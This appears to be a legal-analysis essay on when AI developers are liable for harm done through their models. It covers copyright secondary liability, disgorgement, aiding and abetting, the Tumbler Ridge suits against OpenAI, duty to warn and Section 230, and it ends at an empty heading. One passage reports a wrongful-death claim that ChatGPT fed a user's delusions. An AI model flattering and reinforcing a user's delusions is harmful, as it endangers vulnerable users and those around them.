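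Judges have gradually widened what counts as profiting directly. In *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H. L. Green Co.* (1963), a department store let another firm sell records on its premises, some of which were bootlegs. The store was liable because it could supervise that firm's staff and took a percentage of every sale. In *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996), a flea market operator took no commission from the sellers of counterfeit recordings, but it charged shoppers for admission and parking and sold them refreshments. The court held that this income could be a direct benefit because the cheap counterfeits were a "draw" for customers.

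The music-sharing service Napster lost on the question of financial benefit in 2001 because its future revenue depended on attracting more users, and pirated music attracted them. *Internet Access Providers Can Be Contributorily Liable for Subscribers' Infringements*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that a company can have a direct financial interest without having made any profit. Gaining users because of the harm can therefore be enough to count as a benefit. A free image generator that became popular because it would undress anyone would be in much the same position as Napster. A general chatbot with a few fraudsters among its users would be closer to America Online (AOL), which escaped vicarious liability for pirated material on an online forum because nobody could show that customers had joined for the material or left when AOL blocked it.

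Cox's conduct looked worse than AOL's. The music companies' agent sent it 163,148 notices of infringement during the period at issue. Cox closed 32 accounts for breaking its usage policy and more than 600,000 for nonpayment. The trial judge concluded that Cox had kept infringing subscribers to keep collecting their fees, and the music companies pointed to one who paid $317 a month.

The Fourth Circuit reversed the verdict of vicarious liability against Cox. Subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online, so Cox would have collected the same money if all of them had stopped infringing. The court required that infringement draw customers to the service or lead them to pay more for it. Cox did charge more for faster connections, so good evidence that subscribers bought speed to pirate music might have changed the result. The court didn't need to decide whether Cox could supervise its subscribers.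 The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling for Cox was about the separate contributory claim.

The causal question is useful because it distinguishes between profiting from a wrong and profiting from the people who commit it. The 32 closed accounts still suggest that Cox took unpaid bills more seriously than piracy. But that criticism concerns what Cox knew and how it responded, and it would be just as strong if infringers had paid Cox nothing.

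### Taking the profit from AI companies

Two legal scholars, Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan, want courts to use a different body of law, unjust enrichment, against technology companies. It requires a person who is unjustly enriched at someone else's expense to give up the benefit. Their paper *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* (2024) applied it to social media platforms that profit by steering people towards harmful content. Gordon-Tapiero later applied it to companies that develop deepfake tools. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) lists unjust enrichment and product liability as the two main ways scholars propose to hold developers liable for harm by AI agents.

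A person can be liable for unjust enrichment without being at fault. Someone who receives a bank transfer by mistake has to return it, and a patient who was unconscious when a doctor saved his life has to pay a fair price for the treatment. But fault affects how much the defendant owes. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan give the example of a man who honestly believes a mistaken payment is a family gift and spends it on an expensive holiday. He may not have to repay it all, because he changed his position in good faith. If he had invested the money instead, he would usually return the original sum and keep the profit.

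A wrongdoer has to give up the profit too, a remedy called disgorgement. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate but might have changed the will. No New York statute expressly stopped a murderer from inheriting, but the court gave Palmer's share to his two aunts. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, writing in Lawfare, say the law treats wrongdoers more harshly to deter misconduct, which will persist as long as it is profitable.

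Gordon-Tapiero identifies four ways in which developers gain from deepfake technology: the company becomes more valuable, it saves money by leaving out safeguards, it collects users' data for training, and it sells subscriptions. Suing for these gains would have practical advantages. A victim can often find out which company made a tool even when she can't identify the person who used it. State attorneys general could sue over political deepfakes that harm the public without injuring anyone in particular. Gordon-Tapiero also thinks profits are easier to measure than humiliation or lost trust in elections. A US decision about Facebook's tracking of people's internet use helps her argument. According to Gergen's *Unjust Enrichment in the USA*, the decision allowed people to seek the company's profit from misusing their data even if they couldn't show that the misuse had harmed them.

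Measuring the gains may be harder than she suggests. A developer's market value reflects everything people do with its models, and nobody knows how much of it comes from harmful deepfakes. Savings on safety are easier to estimate, but only after a court decides which safeguards the company should have paid for. The victim would also have to show that the company gained at her expense, even though the subscription money came from the person who made the deepfake.

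Gordon-Tapiero calls these profits unjust mainly because the companies made dangerous design choices. If that is the reason, the companies are responsible because their designs were unsafe, and the benefit mostly determines how much they owe. The law that she and Kaplan describe supports this reading, since judges seldom take the full profit from a defendant who has done nothing wrong.

The choice of amount matters a lot when the loss is much larger than the gain. Suppose a developer sells a voice generator and makes $2 million in profit from customers who use it to imitate people's relatives and beg for money. The victims lose $50 million. Identity checks would have cost the developer $3 million and kept all these customers out.

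| What the developer must pay | What victims recover per dollar lost | Developer's result without checks | Developer's result with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $2 million gain | $3 million loss |
| Its profit ($2 million) | 4 cents | Breaks even | $3 million loss |
| Its profit and the cost it saved ($5 million) | 10 cents | $3 million loss | $3 million loss |
| The victims' whole loss ($50 million) | 1 dollar | $48 million loss | $3 million loss |

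A developer that only has to return its profit will skip the checks, because skipping them leaves it $3 million better off. Counting the saved cost as a gain, as Gordon-Tapiero proposes, makes skipping the checks as expensive as running them, but only if every case ends in a judgment. If victims win half the time, skipping the checks costs the developer $500,000 on average, so it will still skip them. If it were liable for the whole loss, skipping them would cost it $23 million on average, which is ample reason to run them.

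Disgorgement can stop a company from seeking harmful business, but it may not persuade the company to spend money on preventing harm. It is more useful when the company's gain exceeds any loss the victims could prove, as it might with sexual deepfakes.

US law also limits who can use the remedy. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, extend their theory to creative work that companies use to train models. But according to Barry Sookman's blog (2025), a court ruled in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI that federal copyright law displaces such a claim. Victims of fraud wouldn't face that obstacle, because they aren't complaining about copying. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, cannot recover past profits under one of its main powers to go to court. The agency does use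 a remedy called "algorithmic disgorgement", but Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses an argument that the name is misleading, because the remedy makes a company delete a model rather than give up profits.

### Meta's revenue from scam advertisements

Internal documents from Meta show how a company can weigh its gains from other people's fraud. Jeff Horwitz described them in a November 2025 Reuters article, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in $16 billion that year, about 10% of its revenue. In another document, Meta estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud. It expected fines of up to $1 billion.

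Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

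Even if the $16 billion is much too high, Meta's income was tied to the wrong much more closely than Cox's flat fees were. Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud, and it charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win its advertising auctions. Stone said the aim was to make them less competitive, and that tests had found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The higher prices probably did drive some scammers away, but Meta earned more from each suspicious advertisement that still ran, and it set the higher price because it suspected fraud.

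The documents also describe a limit on how much revenue Meta was willing to lose. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this wasn't a hard limit.

In a second article, Horwitz and Tham reported that scams and other banned content had brought in 19% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue before a special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Meta changed several policies at once, so the figures can't show how much difference the team made, but they suggest Meta could reduce these advertisements when it tried.

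This is good evidence that profit gives a company a motive to tolerate fraud, but it doesn't show that Meta wanted its users to lose money. The documents also record plans to cut the share of revenue that comes from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027, though slowly enough to protect the company's forecasts.

Federal judges have since dismissed two suits against Meta. One, in California, was a proposed class action by investors who alleged that Meta's AI tools had enabled scams, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. The judge found that federal securities law barred their state-law claims, so the dismissal did not depend on whether Meta had profited. The other suit concerned fraudulent property advertisements, as reported in MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

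Other cases were continuing in the second half of 2026. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one over fake investment advertisements that used real financial advisers' faces. Section 230 is a US law that shields online services from many claims about what other people post. In what appears to be the same case, a judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" but had not yet ruled on them, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, is fighting the same defence, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). A group of Facebook users has taken its claims to a federal appeals court, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). In September, three people who had lost money to cryptocurrency scams sued Meta, according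 to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

### A customer who pays by use

Developers usually charge API customers by the amount of text the model processes, so the $60,000 the fraudster paid depended on how many messages he sent. If he had given up fraud, he would have stopped sending them and the developer would have lost the money. Cox's case lacked this causal link. It makes no difference that honest customers pay the same rate, since the department store in *Shapiro* also took its usual percentage on legitimate records.

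Supervision in copyright law is also broader than the control that makes someone an agent. The sellers at the flea market in *Fonovisa* didn't work for its operator, but the operator could throw them out, much as a developer can close an account. If the customer had used the model to produce and sell pirated novels, the developer would therefore face some risk of vicarious liability for the infringement.

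US law has no equivalent rule for fraud in general, and extending the copyright rule to fraud would make liability depend on how the developer charges. A developer that charged by use could owe the victims $2 million, while a competitor with the same model and customers but a flat monthly fee would owe nothing. The first developer could escape liability by switching to a flat fee, which would make nobody safer and would let fraudsters send more messages at no extra cost. Billing by use is a fair reason to make the developer give up what it earned from the fraud, but not to make it cover the whole loss.

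The developer also gained less than the $60,000 it was paid. If running the model for this customer cost $40,000, the profit was $20,000. If the developer's machines were full and honest customers were waiting, it could have sold the same capacity to them, so it gained nothing from the fraud.

The timing of the payments matters more than these deductions. Suppose the customer has paid $45,000 when the bank sends the developer a detailed complaint, and the developer leaves the account open and bills the customer another $15,000. The developer has a reasonable case for keeping the $45,000, because it earned that money in good faith by providing a service. It has no such case for the $15,000, just as DISH had none for keeping the gains from calls it knew were illegal. People who lost their savings after the complaint can also argue that the developer owes them more than its fees, because by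 then it knew whom it was helping.

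## Knowledge and intent: when help becomes participation

Before the bank complained, the developer in the fraud example did not know that this customer was stealing people's savings. It surely knew that some of its customers committed fraud, because any company with millions of users has criminals among them. American courts rarely hold a company liable for general awareness alone. They disagree about what more is required, and in particular about whether a company participates in the wrong if it knows exactly whom it is helping and continues to help.

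### Four states of mind

A developer may know only that some of its users do harm. It might estimate that one account in ten thousand belongs to a fraudster without knowing which. It knows much more once it has read a bank's complaint about a customer, opened that customer's account and found the fraudulent messages.

A company is wilfully blind if it strongly suspects wrongdoing and deliberately avoids confirming it. Suppose a manager notices that one account is sending thousands of messages in a bank's name, and tells her staff not to open the logs so that nobody can later prove the company knew. Courts generally treat her as if she knew what the logs would have shown her.

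Intent goes further than knowledge. An engineer who rewrites a customer's fraudulent messages to deceive more people, in return for a share of the takings, wants the fraud to succeed. Few companies come close to this. Most would prefer honest customers but also want the revenue, so the hard cases involve companies that know about the fraud and are largely indifferent to it.

### Video recorders and file-sharing software

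In the 1970s Sony began selling the Betamax, a machine that recorded television programmes at home. Film studios sued for contributory infringement because some owners would use it to infringe copyright. Justice Clarence Thomas recounts the case in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). An appeals court held Sony liable, but the Supreme Court reversed in 1984. Taping a programme to watch later did not infringe copyright, so the recorder had substantial lawful uses. Selling it therefore did not make Sony responsible for the people who misused it. Sony should have known that some buyers would infringe, but the justices found no precedent for holding a seller liable on that basis alone.

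The Betamax rule stops courts from inferring a bad purpose merely because a product can do harm, but it doesn't protect a seller when other evidence shows such a purpose. Grokster and another company distributed software that let people exchange files directly. Although the software also had lawful uses, the Supreme Court held in 2005 that a jury could find both companies liable for inducement, which means actively encouraging others to infringe. The companies had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, declined to build filters, and earned more the more heavily people used the software. The justices noted that without other evidence of intent, a court could not hold a company liable merely for failing to take steps against infringement.

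Suppose two companies sell image generators built on the same model. One advertises its product as a drawing tool, and the other promises pictures of any film studio's characters without a licence. If customers infringe copyright with both, only the second company has induced them to.

### Terrorist propaganda and smuggled guns

Outside copyright, the usual claim is aiding and abetting. *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 federal appeals decision from Washington, D.C., shows how far such a claim can reach. Bernard Welch burgled houses for years and killed a doctor who came home and surprised him. His partner, Linda Hamilton, had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his sales of stolen goods. She was not at the house that night and denied knowing about the burglaries. The judges accepted a finding that she had known the business was criminal, and held her liable for the killing because violence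 is a foreseeable result of burglary.

Forty years later, the Supreme Court started from *Halberstam* in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. A gunman acting for ISIS had killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on 1 January 2017. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US law that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to international terrorism. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, removed too little of its material, and promoted some of it through their algorithms.

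All nine justices sided with the companies. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) describes aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and the family did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on their platforms. Justice Thomas, who wrote the opinion, compared the social media companies to phone companies, which we don't usually accuse of aiding drug deals their customers arrange by phone.

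But he left room for liability in some cases. Very substantial help can partly make up for weaker proof of knowledge. A company might also be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group something especially dangerous. A developer that kept helping a known extremist design a pathogen could not reasonably compare itself to a phone company.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun manufacturers were aiding illegal sales that supplied its drug cartels. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, some of whom sold to traffickers. The US Supreme Court had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, but it ruled unanimously against Mexico. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale or plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were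 responsible. A claim about a whole industry's practices would have needed evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". Mexico also pointed to guns with Spanish-language names that the cartels liked, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that such guns might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

Both rulings depend on how remote the companies were from the crimes. The platforms and gun manufacturers knew that they had some bad customers, but nobody showed that they had knowingly helped with a specific crime.

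### Cox v. Sony

The internet provider Cox knew more than the gun manufacturers did, because the music companies' notices identified the connections that people were using to share pirated songs. Cox warned a subscriber after a second notice, suspended the connection after further notices until the subscriber responded, and could end the service after thirteen. Cox said this stopped 98% of the infringement it knew about. The music companies replied that some Cox employees had been reluctant to lose subscribers' payments.

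The Fourth Circuit had held Cox liable because it supplied a product knowing that the recipient would use it to infringe. On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard. Thomas wrote for seven justices that a service provider is liable for contributory copyright infringement only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways. The provider may have induced infringement, as Grokster did, or it may have sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither. (The justices declined to review the Fourth Circuit's separate ruling on vicarious liability.)

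Ochoa says in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Supreme Court majority seems to have abandoned a standard that appeals courts had used for more than fifty years, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. According to PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels*, Cox welcomed the decision as a sign that internet providers "are not copyright police", while the head of the record industry's association said the company had knowingly facilitated theft.

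Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule was far too narrow. She pointed out that in *Grokster* the Court had expressly left room for other kinds of fault-based liability from the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, including aiding and abetting. In her view, a helper must intend the wrong to succeed, but a court can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it, can be liable for the shooting even if he would have preferred that nobody got hurt.

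Cox avoided liability under her test because the notices it received identified connections rather than people. If a family's connection attracted three notices, Cox could not tell whether the infringer was a parent, a child or a neighbour with the password. The problem was worse when the connection belonged to a smaller internet provider that resold Cox's access to thousands of customers.

Sotomayor warned that the ruling removed an incentive for internet providers to cut off repeat infringers. In 1998 Congress had given providers a safe harbour from copyright claims if they adopted and reasonably carried out a policy of doing so. Providers now have little reason to qualify for the safe harbour because they no longer face the liability it protects against, and Cox's own lawyer conceded that the provision would have no effect from now on. Sotomayor imagined a customer who tells a shop that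 he needs a new connection because another provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell him one without risk.

Thomas answered that the 1998 law created defences, not liability, and that it expressly told courts not to hold a failure to qualify for those defences against a provider. That is a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't address the man in the shop. Sotomayor has the stronger argument on what *Grokster* left open, because it is hard to see why a seller who knows both the buyer and his plan should be safer from liability than one who only advertised a product for unlawful use.

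### What Cox leaves open

*Cox* interprets copyright law. Thomas relied on earlier copyright cases and a comparison with patents, and he did not change the general law of aiding and abetting that he had set out in *Taamneh*. Trademark law has its own rule from *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a case about look-alike drug capsules, in which the Supreme Court said that a manufacturer is responsible if it keeps supplying someone it knows is infringing a trademark. *Cox* also does not affect primary liability, including a developer's liability for its own copying.

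Developers will still cite the ruling, and in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* the law firm Knobbe Martens sees possible implications for generative AI services. If a chatbot's user asks for a chapter of a copyrighted novel and sells the result, a claim of contributory infringement against the developer will now probably fail unless the developer encouraged such requests. The novelist would have a better chance arguing that the developer itself made the copy.

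In the fraud example, the common law matters more than *Cox*. In California, where several large developers are based, a person aids and abets a civil wrong if they know about the specific wrong and give substantial help. A state appeals court held in *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005) that even ordinary banking services can count as substantial help if the bank actually knows they are assisting a particular fraud.

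The developer is therefore safe from liability for the period before the bank's complaint, when it had only general awareness. After the complaint, it knew the customer, the method and the victims' bank. It had received $45,000 of the $60,000 in fees by then. If the losses kept pace with the fees, about a hundred people lost the last quarter of the money, $500,000, after the complaint, and they have a plausible claim. The developer's best reply is that it treated the fraudster like any other customer, just as Twitter treated ISIS like any other user. But the model wrote the fraudulent messages, which is more substantial help than hosting them, and the developer could have ended its part in the fraud by closing one account. Unlike Cox, it also had the messages on its servers and could check who was using the account and for what.

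It is harder to say whether a developer knows about a customer's plan to cause harm if the customer described it only to the model, in a conversation that no employee read. We normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but a model isn't an employee. It would be strange to say that a developer knows everything typed into its system, just as it would be to say that a phone company knows what people say in their calls. An automated warning comes closer to giving the developer notice, at least if the developer set up the warnings so that staff could act on them.

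The anonymous downloader is at the other extreme. A developer that has published a model's weights knows that somebody will misuse them, which is about as much as the gun manufacturers knew. The case of the funded political group depends on what the funder knows when he pays. An executive who gives money to a group without knowing that its contractor uses invented reporters hasn't aided the deception, but if he learns about them, sees that they are still at work and gives more money to pay for them, it is hard to call him a bystander.

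### Rytr and the means to deceive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) once tried to avoid these questions about customers by treating the supply of a tool as a wrong in itself. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant, and one of its features generated customer reviews from a few words and a choice of tone. In a September 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the reviews contained specific details unrelated to the user's input, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

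The Federal Trade Commission has used a theory called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company breaks the law itself if it gives others the means to deceive the public. The Supreme Court accepted the idea in 1922, in a case about a manufacturer that sold shops mostly cotton underwear with labels such as "natural wool". The labels misled the shops' customers, though not the shops themselves. The manufacturer was liable for its own conduct, so nobody had to prove that it shared a particular shopkeeper's dishonest purpose.

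The FTC settled with Rytr under an order that barred the company from selling any service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. They objected that the tool had honest uses and that the agency was punishing a company because its customers might misuse it. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Rytr is therefore a poor precedent for using the theory against developers, although the theory itself survives.

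The review-writing tool is more like the mislabeled underwear than the dissenters allowed. Unlike a label that is false before the goods are sold, a draft review deceives nobody until someone posts it, and an honest customer can correct it first. But if the tool invented experiences that users had never described, as the FTC alleged, an honest customer would have had to delete much of what he had paid for. A general chatbot that writes a review when asked is less like the false label, because people use it for so much else.

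### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then shot six people dead at a school and killed herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to Lior (2026) in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, software flagged her conversations, people at the company reviewed them, and OpenAI decided after internal discussions not to tell the police. OpenAI said the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. She got around the ban by opening a second account (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss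 Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

Families of the Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sued OpenAI in California in April. They called it negligent for failing to report the shooter after it had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had caused the new suits by walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

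The province then sued too. Its most serious allegation, described in Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, is that OpenAI's leaders rejected a recommendation from inside the company to notify the police. If so, OpenAI can't easily argue that nobody could have seen the danger, because some of its staff did.

In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits. It argued that the suits belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, because they raise questions about the local police, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools. The list suggests OpenAI may also blame other institutions for the shooting. In early December a US federal judge refused to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

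Other suits involve killings by ChatGPT users whom OpenAI, as far as is publicly known, had not banned beforehand. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in the litigation over the Florida State University shooting. A widow suing the company has told the court that the amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The state of Florida has also sued, accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to Unpublished's *Canadian mother sues ChatGPT's owner, alleging AI chatbot encouraged her daughter's suicide*.

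The estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI in December 2025, after her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Courthouse News quotes the estate's claim that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusions. In a related federal suit over the same deaths, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to wait for the state courts. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he also remarked that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendants knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

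### Does knowing create a duty to act?

Aiding and abetting fits the Tumbler Ridge case badly. OpenAI stopped serving Van Rootselaar when it learned what she had written, which is nearly the opposite of trying to make her plan succeed. Her second account might change this if staff knew it was hers and left it open, but nobody has shown that they did. The families' negligence claim alleges primary liability for OpenAI's own silence.

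American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from one another, so someone who overhears a threat in a bar may say nothing. The main exception involving dangerous people comes from a California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar told his therapists at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They alerted the campus police, who detained him briefly and released him, and he killed her. The state's highest court held that a therapist who realizes, or should realize, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the likely victims. According to Lior, 29 states now impose such a duty and another 17 permit therapists to give a warning.

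Lior would extend a narrow version of the duty to warn to AI companies. Therapists who warn someone have to break a stronger promise of confidentiality than any chatbot companies have made. She also prefers a negligence claim because it focuses on what people at the company did, so a court can avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot is a defective product. She acknowledges, however, that even trained therapists predict violence poorly, that the user may not have named a victim, and that a company with millions of users would report many harmless people.

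The last difficulty is that when attackers are rare, even an accurate screening system flags mostly innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and the system catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 other users. It would still flag about 10,000 innocent people. If it reported everyone it flagged to the police, fewer than one in a hundred would be dangerous. Many of the others would be novelists, frightened teenagers or people making bad jokes, and some could be hurt when armed officers arrived.

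This is a good argument against making companies report every flag. It is much weaker once trained staff have read a conversation and concluded that the person is dangerous, because their review is supposed to screen out the novelists. If people at OpenAI did recommend telling the police, it would be reasonable to require the company to do so, or at least to have a good reason for overruling them. A threshold of immediate risk also seems too strict, since someone planning an attack may need months to prepare.

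When a developer knows that a particular user is dangerous, some duties should thus arise more readily than others. The developer should stop helping with the plan, which is almost no burden, and make a reasonable effort to keep the person from returning under another name. A duty to warn needs stronger grounds, such as a specific plan or a reviewer's considered judgment. Even if the developer had that duty, the Tumbler Ridge families would have to prove that a report would probably have prevented the shooting. They can't prove this from the chat records alone, because it depends on what the police would have done in the following months.

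### The reward for not looking

Rules based on knowledge can leave a company worse off for monitoring its users. OpenAI is in difficulty over Tumbler Ridge partly because it screened conversations. Had it not done so, it could have said truthfully that it had never heard of Van Rootselaar, but her victims would have been no safer. Lior recognizes that an overbroad duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring, but expects courts to reject wilful blindness when there is clear evidence that serious harm is occurring.

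In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A Hong Kong company had bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, copied nearly everything but its appearance, and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The lawyer found none, and the Court treated withholding that information from him as a deliberate step to avoid learning of SEB's patent.

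The doctrine would cover the manager who tells her staff not to open the fraudster's logs. It would probably not cover a developer that never built any monitoring, because that developer believes some of its customers are fraudsters but has no particular reason to suspect this one and has ignored no evidence. A federal appeals court drew much the same distinction in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a trademark case. EBay knew in general that people sold counterfeit Tiffany jewellery on its site, but it wasn't wilfully blind to particular listings, and it removed those that Tiffany reported. So Lior's reply answers the objection for companies that start monitoring and then stop, but not for companies that deliberately never monitor at all.

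A developer might encrypt its customers' conversations so that its own employees can't read them. Its motive may be to protect patients and lawyers, to avoid liability, or both, and a judge would find little in *Global-Tech* to help tell which. It would be a mistake to treat all such privacy measures as evidence of guilt.

Developers have other reasons to monitor. Fraudsters run up bills on stolen cards, and hospitals and banks want suppliers they can trust. These reasons probably keep large companies from giving up monitoring altogether, but they may not be enough for a small company that sells cheap access to anyone. A legislature could remove the advantage of ignorance by requiring reasonable monitoring from every developer above a certain size, which would make failing to monitor a wrong in itself. It could also protect companies that monitor and respond in good faith, much as Congress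 did for internet providers in 1998. But that protection would be valuable only if companies without it might lose in court.

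## Immunity for intermediaries

The 1998 safe harbour for internet providers covers only copyright. In 1996, Congress had given online services much stronger protection through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, a website operator can learn that a user's post is defamatory, leave it up, sell advertisements beside it and owe the victim nothing. Whether AI developers have the same protection depends on who counts as the author of what their models produce.

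### What Section 230 covers

In traditional defamation law, a newspaper is responsible for a reader's letter that it prints, because an editor chose it. A bookshop is responsible for a book only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the book said. Early online services resembled both. In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe as a bookshop because it didn't review what appeared on its forums. In 1995 a state judge treated its competitor Prodigy as a newspaper because Prodigy removed offensive posts. Prodigy was worse off for moderating its forums, and Congress passed Section 230 largely to remove that penalty.

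Section 230's main sentence, which Reason quotes in full, prohibits courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of "any information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", a definition the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* discusses. Because of the words "in part", a post can have two providers, and a service that is one of them has no immunity for that post.

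Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking. That is why Cox had to defend itself under copyright law.

The leading interpretation of Section 230 comes from *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Days after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about it. The posts told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had no connection to the advertisements. He received death threats and, at one point, a call about every two minutes. Zeran sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts. He argued that Section 230 stopped courts from treating AOL as a publisher, like a newspaper, but still let them treat it as a distributor, like a bookshop, that was liable if it knew what it was distributing. The Fourth Circuit held that the statute barred both kinds of liability.

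After *Zeran*, a host's knowledge of harmful content does not affect its immunity. Suppose the fraudster posts a fake notice from the bank on a public forum, and the forum ignores the bank's complaint. The victims might have a good claim against the forum for aiding and abetting under California law, but Section 230 would probably defeat it.

### Contributing to what makes a post unlawful

Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share a home. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children before they could use the site, and to choose from menus what kinds of people they would live with. Housing groups sued the company for discrimination. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the site had helped to develop the answers and had no immunity for them. The court said a website loses its protection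 if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct".

The site also had a box for additional comments, where some users wrote far more offensive things. Roommates.com kept its immunity for those because it had not asked for anything discriminatory there. The test therefore depends on who supplied the unlawful part of a post, however much other work the website did on it. Judge Alex Kozinski's opinion gives the example of an editor who removes "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal an artwork. That edit creates the libel, whereas correcting the spelling of an existing libel does not.

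Courts usually treat recommending a post to other users as neutral. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites two appeals decisions from 2019 that protected such recommendations. One concerned Facebook's suggestions of Hamas content. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court refused to protect an algorithm that had shown a child a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge". The court reasoned that TikTok's selection of videos was the company's own expression, so nobody else had provided it.

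### Why protect intermediaries at all?

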